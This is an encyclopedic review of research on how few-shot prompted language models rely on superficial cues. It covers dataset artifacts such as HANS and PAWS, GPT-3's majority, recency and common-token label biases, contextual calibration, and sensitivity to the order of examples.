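# Superficial cue reliance in few-shot prompting of large language models, 2021–2022

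## What few-shot prompting is and why it was expected to avoid dataset artifacts

Few-shot prompting gives a language model a task by putting a few solved examples in its input text and letting it complete a new one. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. The method became widely known in May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and showed it translating, answering questions and doing simple arithmetic from such prompts. Researchers call the ability to do a task from the prompt alone in-context learning.

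In 2021 and 2022, several groups studied what language models were taking from their prompts. They found that reordering the examples could change accuracy by tens of points, while replacing the instructions with irrelevant text could leave it almost unchanged. Both results raised the suspicion that the models relied on superficial cues, which are features of the text that tend to accompany the right answer without determining it. Researchers already knew this problem well from models trained with earlier methods, and prompting appealed to them partly because they hoped it would avoid the problem.

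### The parts of a prompt

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) illustrates few-shot prompting with sentiment analysis, which means classifying a text as favourable or unfavourable. The prompt gives two labelled examples, "Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative" and "Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive", and ends with "Input: Amazing. Sentiment:" for the model to complete.

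The recurring words "Input:" and "Sentiment:" form the template, the fixed text around each input, which can also include an instruction. The two solved cases are the demonstrations, each consisting of an input and its label. Their order counts as a separate part of the prompt because the model processes text from left to right, so the order affects what it has computed by the time it reaches "Amazing." The label words "Positive" and "Negative" stand for the classes, and the set of possible answers is the label space. A prompt with two demonstrations is "two-shot"; one with none is "zero-shot", and the model has to rely on the template.

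A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To classify a text, the experimenter compares the probabilities of the label words, ignores the rest, and takes the most probable label as the prediction. Suppose that after the last "Sentiment:" the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.10. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.75 and 0.25, and the prediction is positive. Anything that makes one label word more likely than the other can therefore decide the answer, even if it has nothing to do with the film.

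*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, similarly scored multiple-choice tasks by comparing the likelihood of each possible completion, usually averaged per token so that long answers were not penalized. For two-way tasks, it replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful names such as "True" and "False". The model typically received between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into its input window of 2,048 tokens. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) still defines ordinary in-context learning as choosing the most probable label.

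### Fine-tuning, with and without a template

The established alternative in 2020 was fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. This training gradually adjusts the model's weights towards predicting the right labels. Researchers usually also add a small classifier on top of the model, which starts from random values and learns from the same examples.

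Prompt-based fine-tuning lies between the two and has caused a good deal of confusion, because papers on it also use the terms "prompts" and "few-shot learning". An early version appeared in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020), which rewrites each input as a fill-in-the-blank sentence and maps each label to a word for the blank. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) did this with film reviews. After "No reason to watch it." they appended "It was ___." and compared the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The procedure up to this point is zero-shot prompting, but they then trained the model's weights on 16 examples per class.

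Fine-tuning can change what label words mean to a model. In one comparison, RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on 32 examples reached 92.7% accuracy on a standard set of film reviews with "great" and "terrible" as label words, and 91.5% with "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative. This was enough training to teach it an arbitrary mapping from words to labels. High accuracy with a senseless prompt is therefore less informative after fine-tuning than it would be in a model with frozen weights.

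Several of the best-known results on "prompting" come from models that were fine-tuned on the examples. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) trained the smaller models in their few-shot experiments this way and used in-context learning only with GPT-3. They did so because in-context learning was reported to work well only in the largest GPT-3, which was costly and awkward for academics to use. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on between 16 and 512 examples per label and compared it with the same model before this training. A survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, treats fine-tuning and in-context learning separately, a distinction that matters for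 every experiment below.

### How datasets acquire artifacts

A dataset artifact is a pattern, introduced when a dataset is made, that lets a model score well without doing the task. The standard examples come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the large NLI datasets SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI). Each worker saw a premise and had to write one sentence that was definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

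Workers who write many sentences develop habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. Without the premises, it should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MNLI. Words like "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction, because negation is a quick way to contradict a premise. Some of the habits may come from the instructions, which gave the presence of animals outdoors as a sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

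Word overlap is the shortcut that matters most for the prompting literature. An easy way to write a sentence that follows from another is to delete some of its words, and in SNLI 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found the same pattern in MNLI's training data, where 2,158 pairs with full overlap were labeled entailment and 261 were not. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis, so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and still rely on overlap elsewhere.

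To find out whether models had learned this shortcut, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS, in which overlap does not predict whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" reuses all the content words of "The doctor was paid by the actor" but does not follow from it. They targeted three versions of the heuristic: any reuse of the premise's words, reuse of an unbroken stretch of it, and reuse of a complete grammatical unit such as a clause. For each version, they wrote five sentence templates in which the heuristic gives the right answer and five in which it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They kept the vocabulary simple and the sentences plausible, so that a model could not succeed by spotting implausible statements, such as a book reading a student.

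They then fine-tuned four models on MNLI, including BERT, a leading model at the time. All four were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer. On the other pairs they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set but got every case wrong in which the subject and object trade places. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but crowd workers scored about the same whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so overlap did not mislead them.

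McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, equal to about 8% of its original size, and the same architectures then did very well on HANS, except for one that has no access to word order. This suggests that the earlier failures came mainly from the data rather than the models. But when the added pairs included non-entailed passives and no entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

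In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) did similar work on paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training data, pairs of questions from the website Quora, contained only about 1,000 pairs made up of identical words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. To make harder pairs, they used a program that swapped words of the same type within a sentence and a language model that filtered out unnatural results, producing pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". They also translated sentences into German and back, which reordered the words but mostly kept the meaning. Five people judged each pair. BERT trained on the Quora questions scored over 90% on Quora pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its score on the PAWS pairs to 85%.

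HANS and PAWS are challenge sets, tests in which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. Both are still used, and the weakness they expose persists, at least in small models trained the ordinary way. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where full word overlap does not mean entailment, though the last score varied widely between runs.

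### The argument for prompting

The GPT-3 paper gives three reasons for wanting to avoid fine-tuning: labelled data is expensive, people do not need much of it, and the potential to exploit spurious correlations "grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of the training distribution". Brown and colleagues saw a particular danger in the usual practice of pre-training a large model on a vast body of text and then fine-tuning it on one narrow dataset. They cited the work on HANS and on crowd workers' habits as evidence that fine-tuned models' benchmark scores may overstate how well they do the underlying task.

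Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the correct labels. When word overlap and entailment nearly always occur together in the training data, a model that checks overlap does almost as well as one that works out what the sentences mean. A large model can easily learn such patterns from hundreds of thousands of examples. Few-shot prompting skips this training, so it does not reinforce the shortcut. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists a "reduced potential to learn an overly narrow distribution" among the advantages of the few-shot setting. It also lists avoiding spurious correlations as an advantage of zero-shot prompting, except for correlations that occur very broadly in the pretraining text.

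*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which introduced a model three times the size of GPT-3, repeats the argument in section 6.1. It attributes the problem to the same two causes, enormous learning capacity and narrow training sets, and suggests that few-shot prompting might avoid it because "no parameter updates take place". The paper also tests this claim on HANS, with mixed results.

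The part of the argument about narrow data has good support, since changing the training data fixed the models' failures on HANS and PAWS. The part about expressiveness has weaker support. Du and colleagues reviewed comparisons of smaller and larger versions of the same architectures and found that the larger ones consistently scored higher on data unlike their training set, with a smaller drop from their usual scores. If so, GPT-3's size might have helped it even under fine-tuning, and a good result from prompting would not show that frozen weights were the cause.

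Keeping the weights fixed also does not guarantee that the model learns no shortcuts, because the demonstrations are themselves a tiny dataset, far narrower than MNLI, and are meant to influence the answer. The GPT-3 paper did not test its claim on challenge sets, and its NLI results were in any case too weak to be very informative. On RTE, a small NLI benchmark, few-shot GPT-3 scored 69.0%, against 71.7% for a fine-tuned BERT-large. On ANLI, a benchmark of examples collected specifically to defeat existing models, all the smaller versions of GPT-3 were at chance.

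### Two tests for superficial cues

Researchers checked the claim in 2021 and 2022 with two tests of a model's behaviour. A model relies on superficial cues if its answers change when the experimenter alters something that should not matter, or if they stay the same when the experimenter alters something that should.

The distinction between oversensitivity and overstability is older than prompting. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) used both terms and exposed overstability by adding a distracting sentence to the end of a passage. Models moved away from the right answer because they could not tell the added sentence from one that addressed the question. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues drew the same distinction for image recognition in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). CheckList, the testing method introduced in *Beyond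 Accuracy* (2020), made it part of routine testing with "invariance" tests, where the prediction should stay the same after a harmless edit, and "directional expectation" tests, where it should change in a known direction. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts these edits to in-context learning.

In a few-shot prompt, the first test covers features such as the order of the demonstrations or which class comes last. The second covers the meaning of the instruction and the correctness of the demonstration labels. It also covers HANS, where swapping "doctor" and "actor" should change the answer.

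In a recent example of the second test, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from NLI sentences, which should make most of the questions unanswerable. Every system that answers directly still kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. On 368 newly written items, all eight large language models again kept more of their performance on those in MNLI's style than on those without its cues. No model could have seen these items, so memorising MNLI from the web does not explain this difference. The artifacts thus still help models far larger than BERT get answers right, although it remains open whether models that reason at length before answering avoid this pattern.

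Neither test is conclusive alone. A model that answers "Positive" to everything passes the first perfectly, so stability means little without a measure of accuracy. The second depends on a judgement about what should affect the answer, which is disputable for demonstrations. Someone who already knows what a favourable review looks like may reasonably disregard two mislabelled examples, and a model that learned about sentiment in pretraining might do the same. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether in-context learning picks up a new task from the prompt or only recognises one the model has met before. If the model only recognises the task, an answer that stays the same despite wrong labels could come from knowledge of the task or from a shortcut, and the test alone cannot distinguish the two.

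## Label balance and position: how GPT-3 favoured frequent, recent and common answers

In February 2021, Zhao and colleagues varied parts of GPT-3's prompts that should not affect the answer and measured how much its accuracy changed. They tested GPT-3 models with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion weights (2.7B, 13B and 175B) and the older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion. Six datasets tested classification: SST-2 (whether a film review is favourable), TREC (what kind of answer a question calls for), AGNews (news topics), DBPedia (encyclopedia topics, with 14 classes), and the NLI datasets CB and RTE. LAMA tested fact retrieval by having the model complete sentences such as "Obama was born in". Four more tasks required copying a detail from a sentence, such as the airline in a flight request or the director in a question about a film.

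### How far accuracy moved

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) tested the effect of order by running the 2.7B model on all 24 orderings of ten sets of four SST-2 reviews, with the template fixed. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. Accuracy varied almost as much with only two demonstrations. The model scored 88.5% when a negative review of a Disney sequel came before a positive review of another film, and 51.3% when the two were swapped. The choice of reviews also mattered, but often no more than their order.

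Next they varied the template, writing 15 for SST-2 that included question-and-answer layouts, conversations and text that resembled a web page. The label words ranged from "Positive" and "Negative" to "5" and "0" for star ratings. Some templates gave higher accuracy on average than others, but accuracy with each one still varied widely depending on the choice of demonstrations.

Adding demonstrations did not reliably help, and the variation remained high even with 16. A larger model helped only on some tasks. With four demonstrations on SST-2, the 175B model averaged 93.6% across five random sets of examples, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, while the 2.7B model averaged 59.1% with a standard deviation of 10.2. On CB, however, the 175B model averaged 45.2% with a standard deviation of 19.4. The much-quoted range of 54.3% to 93.4% comes from the 2.7B model on SST-2, where the 175B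 model was far steadier.

Newer models seem to vary less, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ from those of 2021. *Order Matters* (2025) measured 15 models, from the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-5 Nano, and found standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.6 points across orderings and 1.5 to 3.9 points across choices of examples. Order still mattered nearly as much as selection for most of the models, and slightly more for GPT-5 Nano. The effect of the number of demonstrations is also clearer now. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), order sensitivity fell on classification tasks as demonstrations were added, but rose on reasoning tasks.

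### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three tendencies that pull GPT-3 towards certain answers whatever the input is.

GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, a tendency called majority label bias. When a prompt contained more examples of one class, the 2.7B model mostly predicted that class, although the SST-2 test reviews were evenly split. The same bias appeared in fact retrieval. With four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers on LAMA repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, but only 24.7% of the correct answers did. The bias also helps to explain why a single demonstration could be worse than none. On DBPedia, the 2.7B model scored 36.0% with no demonstrations and 25.9% with one, and it frequently repeated the class of its one example.

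The second tendency, recency bias, is to favour answers near the end of the prompt. With two Positive reviews followed by two Negative ones, the 2.7B model heavily favoured Negative. With three Positive reviews followed by one Negative, nearly 90% of its predictions were Negative, so the last label outweighed the majority label. On LAMA, the model gave the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than it should have, the second's 8.3 points, the third's 14.3 and the fourth's 16.1. Recency bias also fits the result with two reviews, where the order that ended with the negative one scored near chance.

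Common token bias comes from pretraining rather than the prompt. GPT-3 tended to give answers that are common in ordinary text, such as "America" on LAMA questions where the right answer was a rarer place. In classification, the effect depends on the label words. DBPedia has equal numbers of articles in each class, yet GPT-3 with no demonstrations predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 classes, the correlation between how often GPT-3 predicted a label and the label word's frequency was 0.67, with frequencies taken from Google Ngrams because GPT-3's training text was not public. Frequency therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation, so something else must also have made some labels more likely than others.

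Some of this behaviour can be defended. Someone who has seen three favourable reviews and one unfavourable one, and knows nothing else, should expect the next to be favourable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for such cases, adds one to each count, which gives a probability of 4/6, or 67%. But the text of a review should easily override this mild expectation. The rule also gives no reason to weight the last example more than the first, and in the prompt with three Positive reviews and one Negative, GPT-3 shifted towards Negative, although the rule favours Positive.

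### Contextual calibration

Together, the three biases usually shifted the model's probabilities towards the same label on every input. For one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave a high probability of "Positive" to favourable and unfavourable reviews alike, so the usual 50% cut-off produced many false positives. A 68% cut-off would have classified 94% of the validation set correctly, because GPT-3 still gave higher probabilities to the favourable reviews.

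Finding the best cut-off directly requires labelled data, which people who use few-shot prompting usually lack. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated the bias by replacing the test input with a content-free string such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give each label a probability of 50% for this input, but with the two demonstrations about subpar acting and a beautiful film, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

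Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability on the real input by its probability on the content-free input and predicts the label with the largest result. If p is the probability of a label on the real input and c its probability on "N/A", the score is:

score(label) = p(label) / c(label)

Suppose a new review gets 55% Positive and 45% Negative, so the uncalibrated prediction is Positive. The scores are:

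- Positive: 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89
- Negative: 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18

Rescaled to sum to one, these become 43% and 57%, which changes the prediction to Negative. The model gave "Positive" a probability above 50% for the review, but an even higher one for "N/A", so after calibration the review counts as evidence for Negative.

With two labels, this is the same as moving the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%, or subtracting a constant from the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the Positive probability to the Negative one. The log-odds are ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 for the new review and ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48 for "N/A". The difference is −0.28, which is below zero, so the label is Negative. Calibration subtracts the same 0.48 from every review's log-odds, so it can never change which of two reviews has the higher probability of being Positive.

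The researchers averaged the model's probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", the empty string and a placeholder for a masked word. Accuracy varied with the input used. With one demonstration on SST-2, it was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with the word "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. For tasks without fixed labels, they applied the same correction to the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer.

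The following figures are average accuracies in percent, with four demonstrations, before and after calibration. They come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Dataset | 2.7B before | 2.7B after | 175B before | 175B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 43.3 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
| TREC | 25.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| CB | 43.5 | 54.2 | 45.2 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 44.0 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| SST-2 | 59.1 | 79.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
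| DBPedia | 61.0 | 66.0 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| LAMA | 35.8 | 37.4 | 62.0 | 61.8 |

The largest gains came where the uncalibrated model did badly. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 30 points, which matches the 175B model's result on AGNews with no demonstrations (43.9% to 73.9%), but the paper also reports a larger gain on DBPedia in the same setting (22.0% to 59.7%). On AGNews without demonstrations, the calibrated 2.7B model beat the uncalibrated 175B model by 19.3 points. Where the 175B model was already accurate, as on SST-2, there was little room for improvement. On the extraction tasks, the improvements with four or eight demonstrations were mostly a few points or less.

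Calibration corrects a constant offset, so it cannot help where the model has not distinguished the classes. On RTE, a two-way task, the calibrated 2.7B model scored only 54.5%. Calibration also left much of the variation between sets of examples in place. On TREC with four demonstrations, the 2.7B model's standard deviation was 11.5 points before calibration and 13.2 after. Calibration sometimes lowered accuracy, as on CB, where GPT-2 with no demonstrations fell from 44.6% to 17.9%.

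The method also doesn't explain why a model has a given offset. It assumes that "N/A" measures the bias that affects real inputs, and that a neutral input should make all labels equally likely. Zhao and colleagues checked the first assumption on AGNews, where their correction came close to the best one of its kind that they could find with labelled data. They concluded that GPT-3 learns "some superficial patterns such as repetition of common answers" from its prompt, but left open what else it learns.

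### Frequent numbers and arithmetic

Common token bias concerns the words a model can answer with, but the frequency of words in the question may matter too. Arithmetic is a convenient test, because a model that can multiply should manage 23 × 18 as well as 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B and two smaller GPT-Neo models. The models' training text, an 800 GB collection called the Pile, was public, so the researchers could count how often each number occurred in it and how often numbers occurred within five words of each other.

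The multiplication questions had the form "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second between 1 and 50. Other questions asked for sums or conversions between units of time. A harder version replaced the operation with "#", so the model had to infer from the demonstrations whether to add or multiply. The measure for each task was the model's accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus its accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

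With two demonstrations, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on questions with common first numbers than on those with rare ones. The gap was 89.9 points when questions were ranked by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. Addition was much easier, with 88.2% correct and a gap of 16.8 points. The gap usually grew with more demonstrations. On the "#" version of multiplication, it rose from 14.1 points with two demonstrations to 39.6 with sixteen, so most of the improvement was on questions about common numbers. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight demonstrations, the model got 99.6% of these right and the gap vanished.

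Even the rare numbers in these tests occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen them often. Razeghi and colleagues say they are "not making a causal claim", and difficulty could also explain the results. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, so ranking numbers by frequency partly ranks them by difficulty. The smaller GPT-Neo models got little right except on common numbers, but this doesn't show whether frequency or difficulty was the cause.

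Later work has changed the training data directly. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added invented tasks to the pretraining text of OLMo models at controlled rates. The models ranged from 4 million to 4 billion weights, and only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Frequency thus affects what a model learns, especially when the model is small. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models with 1.3 billion weights on subsets of one corpus, chosen to match the word frequencies of a group of benchmarks to varying degrees. Models trained on closer matches scored higher on those benchmarks, but their average score on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Choosing documents by vocabulary also changes their subject matter, so the gain may not come from word frequencies alone.

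Imprecise number representations may also explain some arithmetic errors. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that models encode numbers very precisely, but that the remaining imprecision accounts for a large share of their mistakes in elementary arithmetic. Models might encode some numbers less precisely because those numbers are rare, in which case both explanations would hold.

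The preference for common text also appears when the answer is a whole sentence. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding rule was the same. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated the test on a preview of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy ranged from 47% on the least likely answers to 92% on the most likely. How common the task was affected it much less. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order was no harder for it than ordinary sorting, except when every word in the list began with the same letter.

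### Label bias in newer models

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, looked for label bias on a much larger scale, using 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks and ten Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon models, half of them instruction-tuned. They measured how unevenly a model's accuracy was spread across the classes by dividing the standard deviation of the class accuracies by overall accuracy. With two classes of equal size, a model that gets 90% of one and 10% of the other right scores 0.8, and one that gets 70% and 30% right scores 0.4. All the models scored 0.6 or more with two demonstrations or fewer. The score fell to about 0.4 with eight demonstrations, and adding more hardly lowered it further.

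Two of Reif and Schwartz's results disagree with Zhao and colleagues, the first on majority label bias. On 197 two-way tasks with eight demonstrations, an uneven mix of labels made little difference unless at least seven of the eight had the same label. Reif and Schwartz averaged over many tasks and included task instructions in the prompt, whereas the 2021 evidence on label balance came from short SST-2 prompts on the smallest GPT-3. Still, the averages suggest that a three-to-one majority usually matters less than the SST-2 results implied.

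The second disagreement is over the remedy. Reif and Schwartz found that contextual calibration brought little or no gain in accuracy and made the bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. They suspect that the strings it uses to estimate bias, such as "N/A", are too unlike the inputs these models saw in training. Their alternative removes each demonstration from the prompt in turn, has the model label it using the others, and estimates the bias from the resulting probabilities. They average the probabilities within each class first, so that an uneven set of demonstrations does not distort the estimate. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this method gave clearly higher accuracy and less bias than contextual calibration, though considerable bias remained.

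Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied the extreme case, in which a model gives nearly every input the same label. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and three 8B diffusion language models, which produce text by filling in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. All the eight-demonstration prompts they compared had equal numbers of each label. The results depended heavily on the label words. With "circle" and "square", all five models always answered "circle", but with "strong" and "weak", all five worked properly. With "positive" and "negative", four of the five answered "positive" on 88% to 91% of the test reviews. The labels in that prompt alternated and ended with negative, so neither majority nor recency bias can explain the result.

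Their evidence on common token bias is mixed. In 33 of 45 collapsed cases, the model settled on the label it had already favoured with no demonstrations, so models do come out of pretraining with preferences between label words. But when one word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other in ordinary text, the more frequent word won in only 7 of 14 cases, which is chance level. The frequency explanation that Zhao and colleagues offered for DBPedia does not seem to hold for these models.

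Guo and Yuan also compared corrections. Contextual calibration, which subtracts the log-odds for the input "N/A", restored a reasonable balance in 16 of the 45 cases. Batch calibration, which instead subtracts the average log-odds over a batch of test inputs, restored it in all 45. Subtracting the average nearly always splits the predictions fairly evenly, so accuracy is more informative, and it recovered in 36 cases. In those cases, the model had distinguished the inputs but a constant offset had hidden this, as Zhao and colleagues had found with GPT-3. The results support their diagnosis more strongly than their use of "N/A" to measure the offset. Batch calibration's drawback is that it needs many test inputs at once.

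*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the bias depends on the demonstrations, so a system that picks new demonstrations for every query would have to recalibrate each time by rerunning the content-free inputs. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another bias, which arises when label names are several tokens long, and proposes calibrating over the entire label.

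Commercial models can lean towards one class too. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash infer students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI tutor. Given labelled examples, GPT-4o identified 112 of 114 "sensing" learners and none of the 39 "intuitive" ones. Both models already leaned towards "sensing" without examples, and the examples made this bias worse.

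Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, found a modern form of majority label bias in multiple-choice tests. They wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four random options, one arbitrarily marked as correct. They put five of these questions with answers in the prompt and moved the correct option to the same position throughout. Chance is 25%, but some of the 13 open models they tested scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. Using the pattern in the demonstrations is reasonable when the questions are meaningless, since models have no other information, but the same habit seems to affect real benchmarks. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with identical dashes and had models write out the answer in full, accuracy on real questions varied about a third as much with the position of the correct option, though average accuracy fell slightly.

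Position effects in newer models can favour the start of the prompt. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models, including Gemma 4 and Llama 4, several items to process together and varied the position of those with the majority label. Accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangements for every model. It was generally highest when the majority-label items came first, and often below the random baseline when they came in the middle or last. The items were inputs, not demonstrations, so the result does not contradict recency bias in few-shot prompts.

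Label bias can also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether a model's answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They changed only the judge's four demonstrations. With three labelled "Yes", the judge accepted 86.0% of answers on one benchmark, where human annotators accepted 56.5%, and 83.0% on another, where they accepted 63.5%. With one labelled "Yes", its acceptance rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the annotators' on both.

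Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting answers, so extra "Yes" examples reinforced the lean while extra "No" examples only cancelled it. Their results give this little support, because with balanced demonstrations the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did on the first benchmark. They also observed the asymmetry with only one "Yes"-heavy set of demonstrations, which had a different mix of question types from the others. Their evidence that scores vary between sets of demonstrations is stronger. On the first benchmark, adding one demonstration appeared to raise the pipeline's score by 16.1 points over a prompt with none, but the average gain across five different demonstrations was 5.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero with so few samples.

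## Example order: the same demonstrations at near-best and near-chance accuracy

Zhao and colleagues attributed much of the effect of order to recency bias, the model's tendency to predict the last label in the prompt. If recency bias explained the whole effect, a simple rule for placing the labels would prevent bad orders. Two months later, in April 2021, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues looked for a pattern that good orders share and did not find one (*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*).

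### Twenty-four orders of four reviews

In their basic experiment, Lu and colleagues prompted models with the same four SST-2 film reviews, two favourable and two unfavourable, in all 24 possible orders. They tested GPT-2 models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 models with 2.7 to 175 billion, keeping the labels and template fixed. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is chance. The best orders took the 1.5B GPT-2 past 90%, not far from models fine-tuned on more than 60,000 labelled reviews. Accuracy after fine-tuning varies much less, typically with a standard deviation below one percentage point across random seeds.

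They then ran tests on eleven classification datasets, including Subj, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, and the sentiment, topic and NLI datasets that Zhao and colleagues had used. For each dataset, they drew five random sets of demonstrations and ran each set in 24 orders, giving 120 prompts per model, each scored on 256 test examples. The prompts had four demonstrations except on AGNews and DBPedia, where longer texts forced them to use fewer. The full design cost too much to run on the 175B model, so they tested it with only two sets in 12 orders each, which is limited evidence about the largest model.

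### Good orders do not carry over

One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5B GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8B GPT-2, which is from the same family and was trained the same way. To see whether this was typical, Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and computed the rank correlation between models, which is 1 if two models rank the orders identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between GPT-3 2.7B and GPT-3 175B was 0.05.

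That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. On SST-2, order barely affected the 175B model's accuracy, which had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Each of the 256 test reviews is worth 0.4 points, so the model's ranking of the 24 orders rests on differences of one or two reviews. That ranking is probably mostly noise, which wouldn't correlate with anything. The drop from 88.7% to 51.6% is far too large to be explained by such noise.

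The pattern of labels did not predict success either. Two positive and two negative reviews allow six patterns, such as positive-positive-negative-negative, and the patterns that worked best differed from model to model. This limits the recency explanation but does not refute it. Lu and colleagues did not test whether recency interacts with a model's existing bias. A model that already leans towards "positive" might do well when the prompt ends on a negative review, because the two biases cancel, while a model with the opposite lean would do badly with the same prompt.

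Most bad orders led the model to give nearly all test reviews the same label. Contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues' correction for this kind of bias, raised accuracy considerably on the 1.5B GPT-2, but accuracy still varied widely between orders.

In tests on the GPT-2 models, adding demonstrations raised average accuracy, but the variation between orders stayed high and sometimes grew. Lu and colleagues concluded that order sensitivity is probably a fundamental problem of in-context learning regardless of the number of examples. Later work on much longer prompts has contradicted this for classification.

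### How far size helped

On SST-2, mean accuracy rose from 78.0% with GPT-3 2.7B to 93.9% with GPT-3 175B, and the standard deviation fell from 10.7 points to 0.6. On Subj, mean accuracy rose from 49.1% to 71.2%, but the standard deviation also rose, from 2.9 points to 7.3. The 2.7B model's accuracy varied little on Subj because it was guessing. The same pattern appears on CB, where the standard deviation was 0.7 points for the 2.7B model, at 50.4% accuracy, and 5.1 points for the 175B model, at 75.1%.

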